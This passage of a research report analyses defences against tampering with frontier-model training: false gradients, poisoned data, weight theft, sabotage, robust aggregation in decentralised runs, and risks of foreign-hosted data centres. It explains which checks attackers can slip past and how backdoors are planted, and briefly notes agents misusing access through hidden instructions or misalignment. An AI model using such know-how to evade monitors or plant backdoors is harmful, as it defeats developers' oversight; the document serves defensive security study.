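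Other attacks work underneath the signed software. Each server has a small management processor that runs separately from the main system and can change how that system starts up. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code at this level can survive a complete reinstallation. They also cite research on Rowhammer, a technique that reads some memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring ones flip. Researchers have used it on GPUs to alter a model and badly reduce its accuracy without changing its program. For now these attacks are reasons to secure management networks and buy hardware carefully, but they don't show that anyone can control a false gradient this way over a long training run.

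AI agents may weaken the reply further. Guo and Tomlinson argue that agents count as insiders because they act autonomously within the data centre. An agent that repairs failed training jobs needs much of the access an intruder would want. It may misuse that access by mistake, because an attacker has given it hidden instructions, or because it is misaligned. Developers can restrict an agent's permissions as they would an employee's, but code review is more of a problem if agents write changes faster than people can read them and other agents do the reviewing.

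How much gradient checks are worth after all this depends on the chance that a capable attacker still gets through. Let q be the chance that someone tampers with at least 250 steps of a run despite the other defences, d the chance that checks catch it and L the loss they then prevent. The checks pay for themselves if

q · d · L > cost of the checks

Repeating 1 per cent of steps costs about $5 million on a $500 million run and catches such an attack with 92 per cent probability. If catching the attack saves the whole run, the checks pay for themselves when q, the probability of an attack, exceeds 1.1 per cent. This overstates their benefit, because some work is lost even when they succeed. Suppose that q is 3 per cent in a poorly secured cluster, and that better access control cuts it to 0.3 per cent. The expected saving from the checks then falls from nearly $14 million to $1.4 million,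 and security alone no longer justifies their cost. Nobody has published the evidence needed to estimate q for a real developer.

The reliability argument doesn't depend on q, because access control cannot repair a faulty chip. If repeating 1 per cent of steps lets a developer find bad chips early enough to save one day of training, it saves about $9.3 million and covers its cost even if no attacker appears. Reliability doesn't justify repeating every step two or three times, since a developer can find most faulty chips with far fewer repetitions.

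## When closing one route of attack reduces the risk

Checking gradients slows training for nothing if an intruder who finds them guarded can get the same thing through another attack. Card fraudsters wanted only money, which they could get in several ways, so they switched quickly when British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments. Böhme and Moore (2010) report in *The Iterated Weakest Link* that fraud in shops fell, while fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card rose steeply.

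An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor cannot do so by stealing the weights, because theft yields only a copy and leaves the model that customers use unchanged. Unguarded weights are therefore no reason to skip gradient checks against this attacker, but unguarded training data may well be, because the attacker could use poisoned text to create a backdoor instead.

### Which attacks can replace each other

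A developer can test whether two attacks are interchangeable by asking whether someone who had succeeded with one would still want to carry out the other. A criminal who has sold a stolen model has no use for false gradients. Banerjee and Aarne expect financially motivated groups not to corrupt models, because doing so earns little compared with stealing them or holding a company's files to ransom. If a developer prevents weight theft, these groups will probably demand ransoms or target another company rather than tamper with gradients.

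Whether closing one route reduces the risk depends on exactly what the attacker wants. One attacker seeking a backdoor might settle for a model that produces gibberish after a trigger, while another might want a model that secretly works for them without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether poisoned pre-training text could achieve the second aim, since it may require more precise changes than an outsider can make by posting text online. For that attacker, poisoning public data may not be a substitute for submitting false gradients, although nobody has shown that false gradients would work either.

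Weight theft and tampering can become substitutes when the attacker has a broader aim. A government that wants to close the gap with a rival can speed up its own programme with stolen weights or slow the rival down by sabotage. If theft is easy, the government may not bother with sabotage, but it has a reason to reconsider sabotage if the developer then prevents the theft.

Some attacks also make others easier. In a hypothetical scenario that Banerjee and Aarne describe, Chinese operatives steal engineers' passwords and use them to study a company's data filters. They then fill public code repositories with text designed to pass those filters. Stolen weights could also help an attacker, who could use them to test poisoned text in private. Preventing theft would then make a backdoor harder to plant, the opposite of what happened with the bank cards.

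### An example with invented costs

Suppose that an attacker who wants a backdoor can get it by poisoning public data at a cost of 1, by altering data on a training node at a cost of 5, or by sending false gradients at a cost of 20. These figures are invented, and they include the attacker's money, time and skill. If all three routes produce an equally good backdoor, the attacker takes the cheapest, so the cost of an attack is

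min(public data, data on a node, gradients)

The developer makes an attack more expensive only by raising this minimum:

| What the developer has done | Public data | Data on a node | Gradients | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Checked gradients only | 1 | 5 | 60 | 1 |
| Secured public data only | 30 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Secured both data routes | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
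| Secured both and checked gradients | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

Tripling the cost of false gradients achieves nothing while an attacker can poison public data at a cost of 1. Once both data routes cost 30, false gradients become the cheapest route at 20, and checking gradients has some value. But the checks raise the attacker's cost only to 30, because the attacker can then switch to poisoning data. Any money the developer spends to raise the cost of false gradients above 30 is wasted unless the data also becomes harder to poison.

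Treating the three costs as independent, as the table does, is too simple, because altering data on a node and sending false gradients both require breaking into a node. Suppose the break-in costs 4, out of a total of 5 for altering data and 20 for sending false gradients. If the developer makes the break-in harder, raising its cost to 29, altering data costs 30 and sending false gradients costs 45, so false gradients never become the cheapest route. Checks that repeat part of the computation also work against both attacks, because they expose text that an intruder changed in memory as well as false gradients. False gradients are therefore most likely to be the cheapest route where the developer has protected the data better than the nodes, or where the intruder holds a node in the middle of a pipeline, because such a node never handles text.

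An attacker who already controls a node no longer has to break in. Altering data there now costs them 1 and false gradients cost 16, so the data is still far easier to attack. Better access control comes too late to stop this attacker, so the developer has to rely on checking what the node does. Gradients become the cheapest route once both data routes cost more than 16.

### Attackers who fear being caught

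Many attackers worry more about being caught than about the expense. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as a real constraint on states, which risk diplomatic costs and retaliation if someone traces an attack to them, while an employee risks prison. If r is the chance of being caught and K is what the attacker would lose by it, the full cost of an attack is

expense + r · K

Suppose that investigators can trace poisoned data more easily than false gradients, because the text stays in the dataset:

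| Route | Expense | Chance of being caught | Full cost if K = 100 | Full cost if K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 1 | 20% | 21 | 41 |
| Data on a node | 5 | 20% | 25 | 45 |
| Gradients | 20 | 10% | 30 | 40 |

Gradients become the cheapest route once K exceeds 190, even though the developer has done nothing to secure the data. Random checks are then unusually effective because they mainly raise the attacker's chance of being caught. If checking 1 per cent of steps detects a 250-step attack 92 per cent of the time, and detection exposes the attacker, the full cost of using gradients rises above 200. However, finding a false gradient doesn't necessarily reveal who sent it, and if the developer only replaces the chip, the check would deter few attackers.

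The assumption about tracing could also be wrong. Someone who posts poisoned text anonymously may run almost no risk of being caught, whereas breaking into a data centre leaves traces in logs that the attacker may not know about. If the chance of being caught is 2 per cent for public data and 10 per cent for gradients, public data remains the better option for the attacker, however much they fear capture.

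### What a defence has to achieve to pay for itself

The break-even test for random checks extends to any defence, which is worth paying for if

cost < (p₀ − p₁) · L

where p₀ is the probability of a successful attack without the defence, p₁ the probability with it, and L the loss from such an attack. If a defence slows a $1 billion training run by 2 per cent, it costs about $20 million. Against a loss of $10 billion, it has to reduce the probability of a successful attack by 0.2 percentage points, for example from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent.

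The fall in probability has to count all the routes to the same aim. With public data at 1, checking gradients stops almost nobody who wants a backdoor, so p₀ − p₁ is close to zero and the defence isn't worth $20 million even if the loss would be enormous. With both data routes at 30, the checks deter attackers who value the backdoor at between 20 and 30. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance during the run that a capable attacker will want a backdoor, and a one in five chance that this attacker's valuation falls in that range. The checks then reduce the probability by 0.2 percentage points and just break even. (Attackers who value the backdoor at more than 30 will poison the data instead.)

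Sabotage needs a separate calculation, because an attacker who wants to delay a rival may have different routes available than an attacker with another goal. If checks on gradients also stop some sabotage, the developer should include that in the checks' total benefit.

How much a defence must reduce the probability depends on whose losses L includes. If L covers only the $1 billion run, the same defence has to reduce the probability by 2 percentage points, ten times as much as when L is $10 billion. A loss of $10 billion would probably include harm to customers and to people who never dealt with the developer. The developer may not have to pay for much of that harm, so a defence can be worthwhile for a country but a bad investment for the company.

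### How much to spend on one threat

The break-even rule can reject a defence that costs too much, but it doesn't say how much protection to buy. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, addressed that problem with a model that has shaped much of the later research. In their notation, t is the probability that someone attacks, v the probability that the attack succeeds without further protection, and λ the resulting loss. Spending z on security reduces v to S(z, v), so the expected net benefit is

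[v − S(z, v)] · tλ − z

A company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Take a 1 per cent chance of a successful attack that would cost $10 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. One of the formulas that Gordon and Loeb consider is

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)

where α measures how productive the spending is. If α is such that the first $25 million halves the probability, that money saves $50 million. The next $25 million only brings the probability down from a half to a third of its original level and saves about $17 million, so the company should stop at $25 million.

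For two broad families of formulas, including this one, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. In this example, the limit would be $37 million, and a 2 per cent slowdown would cost more than half of that. If the probability of a successful attack were 0.1 per cent, the limit would be $3.7 million, which is too little for the slowdown but enough for some record-keeping.

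The 37 per cent limit doesn't hold for every formula. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* describes cases that meet the original conditions and justify spending up to half of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raises that share to close to 100 per cent. This can happen when enough money removes a threat completely. If every dollar removes the same amount of risk, and $90 million would remove all of a $100 million expected loss, the company should spend the whole $90 million.

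Gordon and Loeb also assumed a single threat whose likelihood doesn't depend on what the company spends, but a training cluster faces several threats from attackers who react to its defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) extends the model to an attacker who also chooses how much to invest, and concludes that the defender should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model recommends. The best amount to spend can also jump as the system's initial vulnerability changes.

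The model's assumption that security spending can rise smoothly, with no large initial outlay, fits some gradient defences better than others. Once a developer has built the software to repeat training steps, it can raise the share it repeats from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. A majority vote needs at least three full copies of each gradient, so it requires a large outlay from the start. The model also leaves out catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, which are people's greatest worries about frontier AI.

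For a training cluster, Gordon and Loeb's most misleading advice would be that a company may do better to neglect its most vulnerable information. This makes sense for separate assets, such as a customer list and a business plan, but much less sense for several routes to the same model. They point out that protecting something almost anyone can reach may cost too much for too little benefit, which describes text from the public web rather well. But if a developer gives up on filtering that text and guards the nodes instead, an attacker who wants a simple backdoor will use the web.

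### Defending against one weakness at a time

Böhme and Moore's model allows for several routes of attack. In each round, the defender decides which attacks to block, and the attacker then uses the cheapest remaining one if it is profitable. The attacker knows what each attack costs, but the defender has only an estimate. The defender therefore learns from an attack which weakness to fix next.

In their numerical example, 25 possible attacks threaten an asset worth $1 million. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each of the others costs $1,000 more than the one before. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. Böhme and Moore compared a defender who has to choose every defence at the start with one who can add more later:

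| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences, if chosen only once | Rounds with an attack | Defences at the start, if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can wait builds three fewer defences at the start than one who has only one chance, and accepts more attacks. The defender who can wait still gets a higher return on security spending, 52.8 per cent compared with 31.2 per cent, because less money goes on defences that turn out to be unnecessary. When uncertainty is high, a defender with only one chance does best to give up, while one who can wait still blocks the most likely attacks.

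This supports a developer who secures data first and waits for evidence of gradient tampering before paying for gradient checks. But waiting makes sense in the model only because the defender can see when an attack has happened. Fraud shows up on bank statements, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses its trigger, and subtle sabotage may look like a disappointing training run. Several gradient attacks could therefore succeed before the developer notices one.

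The losses differ as well. In the example, an attack destroys only a fortieth of the asset's value, so the defender can learn from a few attacks without losing much. Losing most of a $1 billion training run, or releasing a backdoored model to millions of customers, would do much more harm. A developer also can't always add a defence in the next round, because new chips and buildings take years. Böhme and Moore found that when defences need a large initial investment, a moderately uncertain defender who can add more later should build more of them at the start.

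A developer can also reduce its uncertainty without waiting for an attack. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds secure software engineering to Böhme and Moore's model, as an early investment that helps the defender learn about its weaknesses and makes attacks more expensive. For gradient tampering, the closest equivalent would be to hire a team to plant backdoors in test models, through both poisoned text and false gradients, and record how much effort each method took. The developer could then replace the invented costs of 1, 5 and 20 with measured ones.

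### Preparing now and paying later

A developer can take a middle position between protecting gradients at once and ignoring them. It keeps training transcripts (the records of data, code, settings and saved weights needed to repeat a run), makes its runs repeatable and pays for research now, but puts off defences that slow every training step. If the danger grows, it can add a defence such as a robust rule for combining gradients to next year's run, but it can't recreate records it didn't keep of this year's.

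The records are fairly cheap to store. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights and the Adam optimiser's two running averages take up 12 TB at 4 bytes per number. Saving them every 1,000 steps over 940,000 steps takes about 11,000 TB. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storage costs about $230,000 a month, compared with $20 million for a 2 per cent slowdown.

With these records, an auditor can load one saved version, repeat the next 1,000 steps on the logged text, and compare the result with the next saved version. On a $1 billion run, each repetition costs about $1 million. Repeating a few randomly chosen segments would probably reveal only tampering that lasted for most of the run.

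The old versions are more useful once someone has found a backdoor in the finished model. An investigator can test the trigger on the version from halfway through the run, then on the one from a quarter or three quarters of the way through, depending on the result. About ten tests narrow 940 versions down to the stretch in which the behaviour appeared. Repeating the training for that stretch with the logged text helps show how the backdoor got there. If it appears again, the text probably caused it. If it doesn't, the investigator should suspect false gradients, text that someone altered on a node, or a faulty chip. A backdoor may also build up gradually or fade and return, so the investigator would have to measure its strength in each version and might need to repeat several stretches.

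Repeatability is the hardest part to achieve without much overhead, because bit-identical arithmetic can slow every step, and the middle position is meant to avoid that slowdown. Without bit-identical arithmetic, rounding differences can grow over 1,000 steps until repetitions without tampering end with visibly different weights. A developer could start by repeating a few stretches of training several times on machines it trusts, to learn how much variation is normal. If that variation would hide slow tampering, the developer needs bit-identical arithmetic or has to save more versions of the model in the stretches it wants to check.

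The transcript also creates a new risk, because every saved version is another copy of the weights that a thief could steal. Old versions need the same protection as the current one, and are preferably kept on storage that training nodes can add to but not read or overwrite. That would also stop an intruder on a node from altering the evidence.

Banerjee and Aarne offer some support for waiting. They think states are unlikely to invest heavily in sabotaging AI at its current level, because there is no urgent race between the United States and China and AI is not yet essential to weapons. But they think this could change soon and that it is prudent to prepare early. They want the US government to organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models, and to recruit three programme managers for research into detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling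 AI systems. These proposals are not specific to gradients, but the same programmes could measure how difficult gradient tampering is and look for less demanding checks.

The weakness of the middle position is that records don't stop an attack. A rival that only wants to delay a model may succeed even if investigators later work out what happened. A developer should therefore decide in advance what would make it start paying for stronger defences. Good reasons would include tests showing that false gradients had become cheaper for an attacker than poisoned data, or reruns of parts of the training that differ from the original by more than rounding or faulty chips can explain. Stronger defences also become easier to justify as they get cheaper. If research cut the slowdown from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the defence would cost $2 million on a $1 billion run, and it would break even if it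 lowered the probability of a $10 billion loss by 0.02 percentage points.

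## Training shared by parties that do not trust each other

A company that owns its whole cluster can vet its staff, sign its data and lock down its network before it adds gradient checks. Parties that train a model together on their own machines can't do any of this for one another. Each already has full control of its own hardware and software, which an intruder would have to break into a company's cluster to get. The parties also often receive the weights by design, so they have no need to steal them. They can mainly check the gradients or intermediate results that each party sends.

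How much this raises gradient tampering in the ranking depends on who is sharing the training. In an open volunteer network, strangers lend their computers and usually train on public text that a coordinator assigns to them. Organisations that pool private data, such as hospitals, exchange gradients to avoid handing over the data itself. Each therefore decides what it trains on, and the others can't inspect it. Governments might also run joint projects, which people often compare to the physics laboratory CERN. Members of these projects could train on assigned data or on their own private data, but there would be a few powerful members instead of hundreds of small ones.

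Weight theft still matters in some of these projects. Governments that share a model would want to keep it from everyone else, and each member's copy is another that could be stolen. Some volunteer networks try to keep the full weights even from their own members. Pluralis Research split its Pluralis-8B model into seven stages so that no contributor holds all of it, and Avraham and colleagues hope this will keep the model's value with the people who trained it. Someone who ran a machine in every stage might still assemble a copy, though the team cites another technique meant to prevent this.

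### How peers can check one another

The protocol that Gorbunov and colleagues published in 2021 lets volunteers train together without trusting any particular machine. It assumes that every participant, or peer, holds the full model and can read the whole dataset, and that fewer than half of the peers are malicious. A public random number decides which examples each peer trains on, so anyone can repeat anyone else's work. With 16 peers, one step goes as follows:

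1. Each peer computes its gradient, cuts it into 16 parts and publishes a fingerprint of every part.
2. Peer 1 collects everyone's first part, peer 2 everyone's second part, and so on. Each peer combines the parts it has collected, publishes a fingerprint of the result and sends the result to the others.
3. Once the fingerprints are fixed, the peers jointly draw a random number that none of them can predict or influence.
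4. They use this number to test whether each peer combined its parts correctly.
5. The number also picks one or more validators. In the next step, a validator repeats another peer's gradient instead of computing its own, and compares the fingerprints.

If a validator reports a mismatch, all the other peers repeat the disputed computation. They ban the accused if the report is true and the validator if it is false. (The paper cites the Code of Hammurabi for this rule.)

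Some misconduct, such as refusing to send data, is hard to prove, so a peer can have any other peer removed by agreeing to leave as well. Malicious peers gain nothing by using this rule against honest ones. If 7 of 16 peers are malicious and one of them leaves with an honest peer, 6 of the remaining 14 are malicious, a slightly smaller share.

The test in step 4 relies on how the peers combine their gradients. They look for a value x at which the differences between the gradients and x add up to zero, after shortening any difference longer than a limit τ:

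Σ (gᵢ − x) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0

Suppose three peers send 1, 2 and 100 for some weight, and τ is 1. The plain average is about 34, but this rule gives 2. The differences from 2 are −1, 0 and 98, and once the 98 is shortened to 1, they add up to 0. If the peer in charge reports 3 instead, the shortened differences are −1, −1 and 1. These add up to −1 rather than 0, which exposes the false result.

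A real gradient part has too many entries for the peers to exchange all their differences, so each peer multiplies its differences by a shared random vector and publishes the resulting single number. These numbers must also add up to zero, and a false result will almost certainly make the total nonzero. Malicious peers could publish wrong numbers to cover for each other, so the validators check the published numbers too.

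In an open network, one attacker can also sign up under many names. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest that newcomers should have to compute gradients honestly until they have passed a set number of random checks, and only then contribute. Suppose that number is ten, and an attacker splits one GPU evenly between two identities, sending made-up gradients for whichever one it isn't working on. Each identity has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all ten checks, so the attacker does better to run one identity honestly. A banned attacker can come back under a new name, but has to repeat this work each time.

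### What the checks caught and what they cost

Gorbunov and colleagues first tested the protocol on an image classifier, with 7 of the 16 peers malicious. One validator per step was enough to stop every attack except one, in which the attackers coordinate to send values just inside the normal spread. Stopping that attack took two validators. The honest peers usually banned all the attackers within about 150 steps. That is roughly as expected, since with one validator an honest peer checks a given attacker on about one step in 27 (9/16 × 1/15).

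Two validators in a group of 16 machines use an eighth of the group's computing power. A larger group can devote a smaller share to validation. When 64 machines trained ALBERT-large, a small language model, four validators used a sixteenth of the computing power and were enough for the group to ban all 31 attackers in 100 to 150 steps.

The time needed to combine the gradients is less clear. The paper reports that the rule took between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds on an ordinary processor, or under 4 per cent of a 28.56-second training step. But it also attributes 4.6 seconds of that step, or 16 per cent, to the rule and doesn't explain the difference. Sending data took most of the rest of the step.

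These experiments showed that training recovered, but they didn't measure what the attackers might have left behind in the 100 steps or more before the group removed the last of them. Souly and colleagues' language model learned a simple backdoor from about four poisoned batches, so a group that bans its attackers this quickly may still have to go back to earlier weights. The language-model experiments also used the same type of GPU in every machine. Volunteers own many types, which can round differently, and honest gradients that differ only by rounding have different fingerprints.

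### Watching what passes between stages

Each peer in this protocol needs enough memory for the whole model, so most home computers can't help train a large one. Splitting the model into pipeline stages removes this requirement, but a malicious worker can then also corrupt the intermediate results that other workers build on. SENTINEL, a defence that Dolatabadi and colleagues developed at Pluralis Research, monitors these results without repeating the computation.

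All traffic between stages goes through trusted machines called verifiers. Each verifier keeps a running average of the intermediate results that the workers in a stage produce:

mₜ = 0.9 · mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 · (average result in step t)

The verifier keeps a similar running average for the gradients passed back. When a worker submits a result, the verifier measures its distance from that average in four ways, including the average size of the differences and the share of entries with the opposite sign. It then compares each measurement with those from recent honest results. The limit is usually 1.5 times the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) from the median, and SENTINEL adjusts it to keep false alarms rare.

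Honest workers sometimes send odd results, so a verifier bans a worker only after five violations and cancels one violation after 100 clean steps. It bans a worker immediately for a result 100 times over the limit. The verifier also warns verifiers further down the pipeline, so that they don't blame honest workers for results computed from a corrupted input. During the backward pass, it sends the affected workers the average gradient instead of the real one, so that a suspect notices nothing unusual.

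In the main test, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. Without an attack, the error after 5,000 steps was 3.82:

| What the malicious workers sent | Share caught | Error with SENTINEL | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros as intermediate results | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Intermediate results from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
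| Noise in the normal range, as intermediate results | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Noise in the normal range, as gradients | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients with all signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

The team argues that attacks which escape detection do little harm. The harm is small compared with an error of 11.76, but a rise from 3.82 to 3.99 still means that the model gives the correct next token about 16 per cent less probability on average. That might be enough for a saboteur who only wants a rival's model to underperform.

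SENTINEL's results varied more in other set-ups. It missed almost a third of the attackers in the run with 4 billion weights and 176 workers. With 1.2 billion weights, it caught none of the workers that added random noise to their intermediate results, and when attackers sent old results, more than 60 per cent of the workers SENTINEL flagged were honest. With 256 workers on the smaller model, it missed about three quarters of the attackers that added noise.

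Dolatabadi and colleagues also tried attackers who knew the method, tracked the running average themselves and drifted away from it in a chosen direction. SENTINEL caught them all. But this drift was strong enough to wreck undefended training, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a weaker drift.

The cost is low because the verifiers do little work. The team estimates that renting a verifier costs $0.154 an hour, compared with $1.212 for a worker.

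SENTINEL's verifiers check what passes between stages, but not the updates that workers within a stage average among themselves, so a worker could pass on correct results and still falsify the update to its own layers. The paper leaves that attack to robust aggregation and lists backdoors among the remaining threats. SENTINEL also needs honest workers to run the first and last layers and all of the first 1,000 steps, and a trusted party to run the verifiers. A company that recruits volunteers can fill these roles itself, but rival companies or governments would first have to agree on who should.

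### What the largest shared runs checked

The largest model that strangers have trained together appears to be Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run on 1.1 trillion tokens that anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, with a blockchain to coordinate the participants and reward them for their work. Most earlier runs of this kind were smaller or admitted only approved participants:

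| Run | Weights | Who could take part | Safeguard described |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved participants | Choice of participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | Approved participants | Choice of participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone with the hardware | Tests of whether each update helps |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | Anyone | Software check on joining; company machines do the averaging |

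In Covenant-72B, each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps and then submitted the total change to the weights in compressed form. A validator checked a submission by applying the change to the model and measuring whether the error on a small batch of text went down, which avoided repeating all 30 steps. It checked only some participants in each round, but kept a running rating of everyone.

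The validator also checked whether an update helped more on the text it had assigned to the participant or on other text. An update that helped more on other text earned a negative score, because the participant had probably copied someone else's work or skipped its own. The system rescaled the updates before combining them so that none could dominate because of its size.

These tests measure whether an update is useful, not whether the participant computed it correctly. An update that lowers error on ordinary text but also teaches the model a backdoor would probably pass, since Hu and colleagues' backdoored models did about as well as clean ones on general tests.

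Pluralis-8B relied more on controlling the software. According to Avraham and colleagues, a gatekeeper checked each contributor's software package on joining to prevent malicious behaviour. Contributors sent their weights to Pluralis's own machines for averaging, which stopped them from falsifying the total. The worker program also shut itself down if it found invalid values in its gradients or missed two of its last three averaging rounds. These rules help against faults, but a contributor who managed to alter the program could remove them. The averaging gave more weight to workers that had processed more examples, and the workers published those counts themselves. A worker might gain influence by exaggerating its count, unless Pluralis compared the counts with other records.

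The record for size is disputed. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, using technology it had developed with the telephone company China Mobile. 0G Labs doesn't describe that run as open to strangers, and it presents verification as a feature of a new public run it began in March 2026. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) reports that participants in another blockchain project had produced models of up to 14 billion weights, and lists disruption by malicious participants as one of three basic limitations of earlier systems.

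All these runs are small by frontier standards. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that decentralised runs are about 1,000 times smaller than frontier ones, but are growing 20-fold a year while frontier runs grow fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five years, though such rates seldom last that long. Corrupting an open model today also does much less damage than corrupting a frontier one.

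### Why a small group cannot outvote a cheat

Robust aggregation works only if more than half of the participants are honest. That is a reasonable hope in a network of hundreds, but with two equal partners, a single dishonest one breaks the condition. If one partner proposes changing a weight by 2 and the other proposes 6, a median or similar rule can't identify which one is lying, because the evidence against each is the same.

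With three parties, one cheat is outvoted but still has a lot of influence. Suppose the honest parties propose 2 and 6 for a weight's gradient. If the parties take the median, the cheat can't push the result outside that range but can choose any value within it, and can do the same for every weight in the model. With 25 workers, one cheat has little influence over the median because the middle honest values lie close together. If the parties instead take an average and limit the length of each gradient to c, one cheat can move the result by up to 2c/3 among three parties, compared with 2c/25 among 25.

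Bareilles and colleagues proved a limit for all such rules that supports the same conclusion. The limit is f/(n − 2f), where f of the n participants are malicious. It rises from 0.043 when one participant in 25 is malicious to 1 when one in three is. At 1, the malicious participant can, in the worst case, shift the result by as much as the honest gradients typically differ from their own average. When half the participants are malicious, the formula divides by zero, so no rule can guarantee any limit on the shift.

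Adding machines doesn't help if the same few parties own them. Three companies that contribute 25 workers are still three parties, and if one of them supplies 13 workers it has a majority by itself. A pipeline needs an honest majority in every stage as well as overall. Dolatabadi and colleagues proved that with p stages of d workers each, assigned at random, every stage has an honest majority with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the number of malicious workers is no more than

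dp/2 − p·√((d/2)·ln(p/ε))

For 16 stages of 100 workers each and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formula allows 492 of the 1,600 workers, or 31 per cent, to be malicious. With only eight workers per stage, the result is negative, so the formula offers no guarantee.

Two parties can still catch each other cheating by repeating computations instead of voting. If both have the data, the honest one can rerun a suspicious step and see whether the other lied. Its word alone can't prove this to outsiders, but a referee both sides accept could settle the dispute, as in *Verde*. If they can't agree on a referee, the honest party can leave the project with the last weights it trusts. It loses the other side's future help and any work done after those weights, but this is a much smaller loss than finishing a corrupted model.

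### Why honest gradients can look false

Both voting and monitoring assume that honest participants send similar results. This is mostly true when participants train on the same public text, but a children's hospital and a hospital for the elderly will send quite different gradients for the same model. A rule that discards outliers may exclude whichever hospital is unusual, even though it was included because its patients are different.

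No better rule can fully solve this. Suppose two of three hospitals propose 0 for some weight and the third proposes 3. If the third is honest and simply has different patients, the right answer is the average of all three, which is 1. If it is lying, the right answer is 0. The proposals are identical in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer in both and be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. Gorbunov and colleagues cite a general proof that when some participants may be malicious and there is no data that everyone can sample, no method can guarantee getting arbitrarily close to the best model. A company avoids the problem by shuffling its text among its workers, but hospitals can't shuffle their records without sharing them.

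SENTINEL would have similar trouble, because it flags workers whose results are far from the average of their stage. Covenant-72B scores each update by its effect, but that score depends on whose data the validator uses. An update that improves the model for the children's hospital may not improve its results on a test set of mostly older patients. The hospitals could ask for a test on the contributor's own records, but then they would have to trust records they can't see.

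### Correct gradients from bad data

When participants in a volunteer network train on assigned public text using their own machines, security depends almost entirely on gradient integrity, because they have no legitimate say over the data. This is much less true when participants bring their own data.

In one attack that Gorbunov and colleagues tested, malicious peers computed their gradients correctly but from images with the wrong labels, so that the model would learn to confuse the categories. The validators could catch them because everyone had the dataset and knew the right labels. If the images had been private, the validators would have had to rely on the owner's labels. Even a validator allowed to repeat the computation on the owner's files would have got the same gradient and approved it.

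A partner with private data therefore has little need to falsify gradients. Farhadkhani and colleagues' equivalence proof covers nearly this situation. In language-model training, a partner who supplies a third of the text can also insert 250 poisoned documents far more easily than someone who has to get them past a company's web filters. For organisations that pool private data, data poisoning still ranks above gradient tampering as a threat. They would gain more from limiting how much any partner can change the model and testing the resulting model for each partner's users.

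Gradient checks still have some value for partners that do not trust each other if each first publishes a fingerprint of its dataset. An auditor with access to the files, or confidential computing hardware, could then confirm that a partner's gradients came from that dataset. The partner can still poison the data before training starts, but can no longer adapt the attack to what the others send. Boudou and colleagues found that false gradients do more harm than poisoned data when attackers can adapt in this way. If a backdoor turns up later, the auditor can also demand the files that match the fingerprint.

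Governments in a joint project could avoid much of the difficulty by agreeing on one dataset at the start and letting every member screen it. Each could then check any other member's work by repeating it, without needing a majority. They would have to leave out any secret data they had hoped to contribute, and poisoned text that they all missed would still pass every check.

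## Training on computers hosted in another country

A developer that rents a data centre abroad has only one other party to worry about, the host, but the host owns the building and often the machines. OpenAI and its partners are building a very large site in the United Arab Emirates and want others elsewhere, so it matters whether a developer could safely train a frontier model at such sites.

### What the host controls

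A remote intruder has to break in and then avoid discovery, whereas the host's technicians already have physical access to the machines. During ordinary maintenance, they can open a server, take it away for repair, or attach a device to a cable.

The host usually runs the network, including the equipment that enforces any cap on outbound traffic, so a cap does little to restrain it. Its staff could also carry the weights out on drives. Splitting the model across many nodes limits what one node can read, but the host can access all of them.

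The host also supplies the power and cooling. Some chips miscalculate only when they are hot or heavily loaded, so a host that let a few racks overheat might cause more wrong results without leaving proof of tampering. This sabotage would be crude, and it would be useless for planting a backdoor.

How much of this power an attacker uses against the developer depends on who the attacker is. If an intruder has infiltrated an honest host, perhaps by bribing a technician, the host's guards and repair records still help protect the developer, and the intruder can reach only some of the machines some of the time. A host under pressure from its government might cooperate once, for example by letting officials copy some drives, and the law might forbid it to tell the developer. But it would probably resist weeks of interference that could ruin its business. A hostile host can prepare the machines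 before the developer arrives and interfere throughout the training run.

A company and its government can be hard to separate. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, the company leading the Emirati project, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. A developer can't count on such a company to refuse a government order, though this is not evidence that G42 would interfere with a customer's work.

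### When theft is the first worry, and when it isn't

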